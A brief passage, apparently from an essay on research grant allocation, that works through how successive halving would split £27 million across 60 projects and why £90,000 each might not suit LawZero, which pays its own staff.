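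Successive halving spends a fifth of its budget in the first round. With £27 million, that would have meant about £90,000 for each of the 60 projects and £21.6 million in reserve for those that did well. A professor with a salary and a laboratory could learn a lot with £90,000, but LawZero has to pay its own staff and might not have been able to start with that amount.
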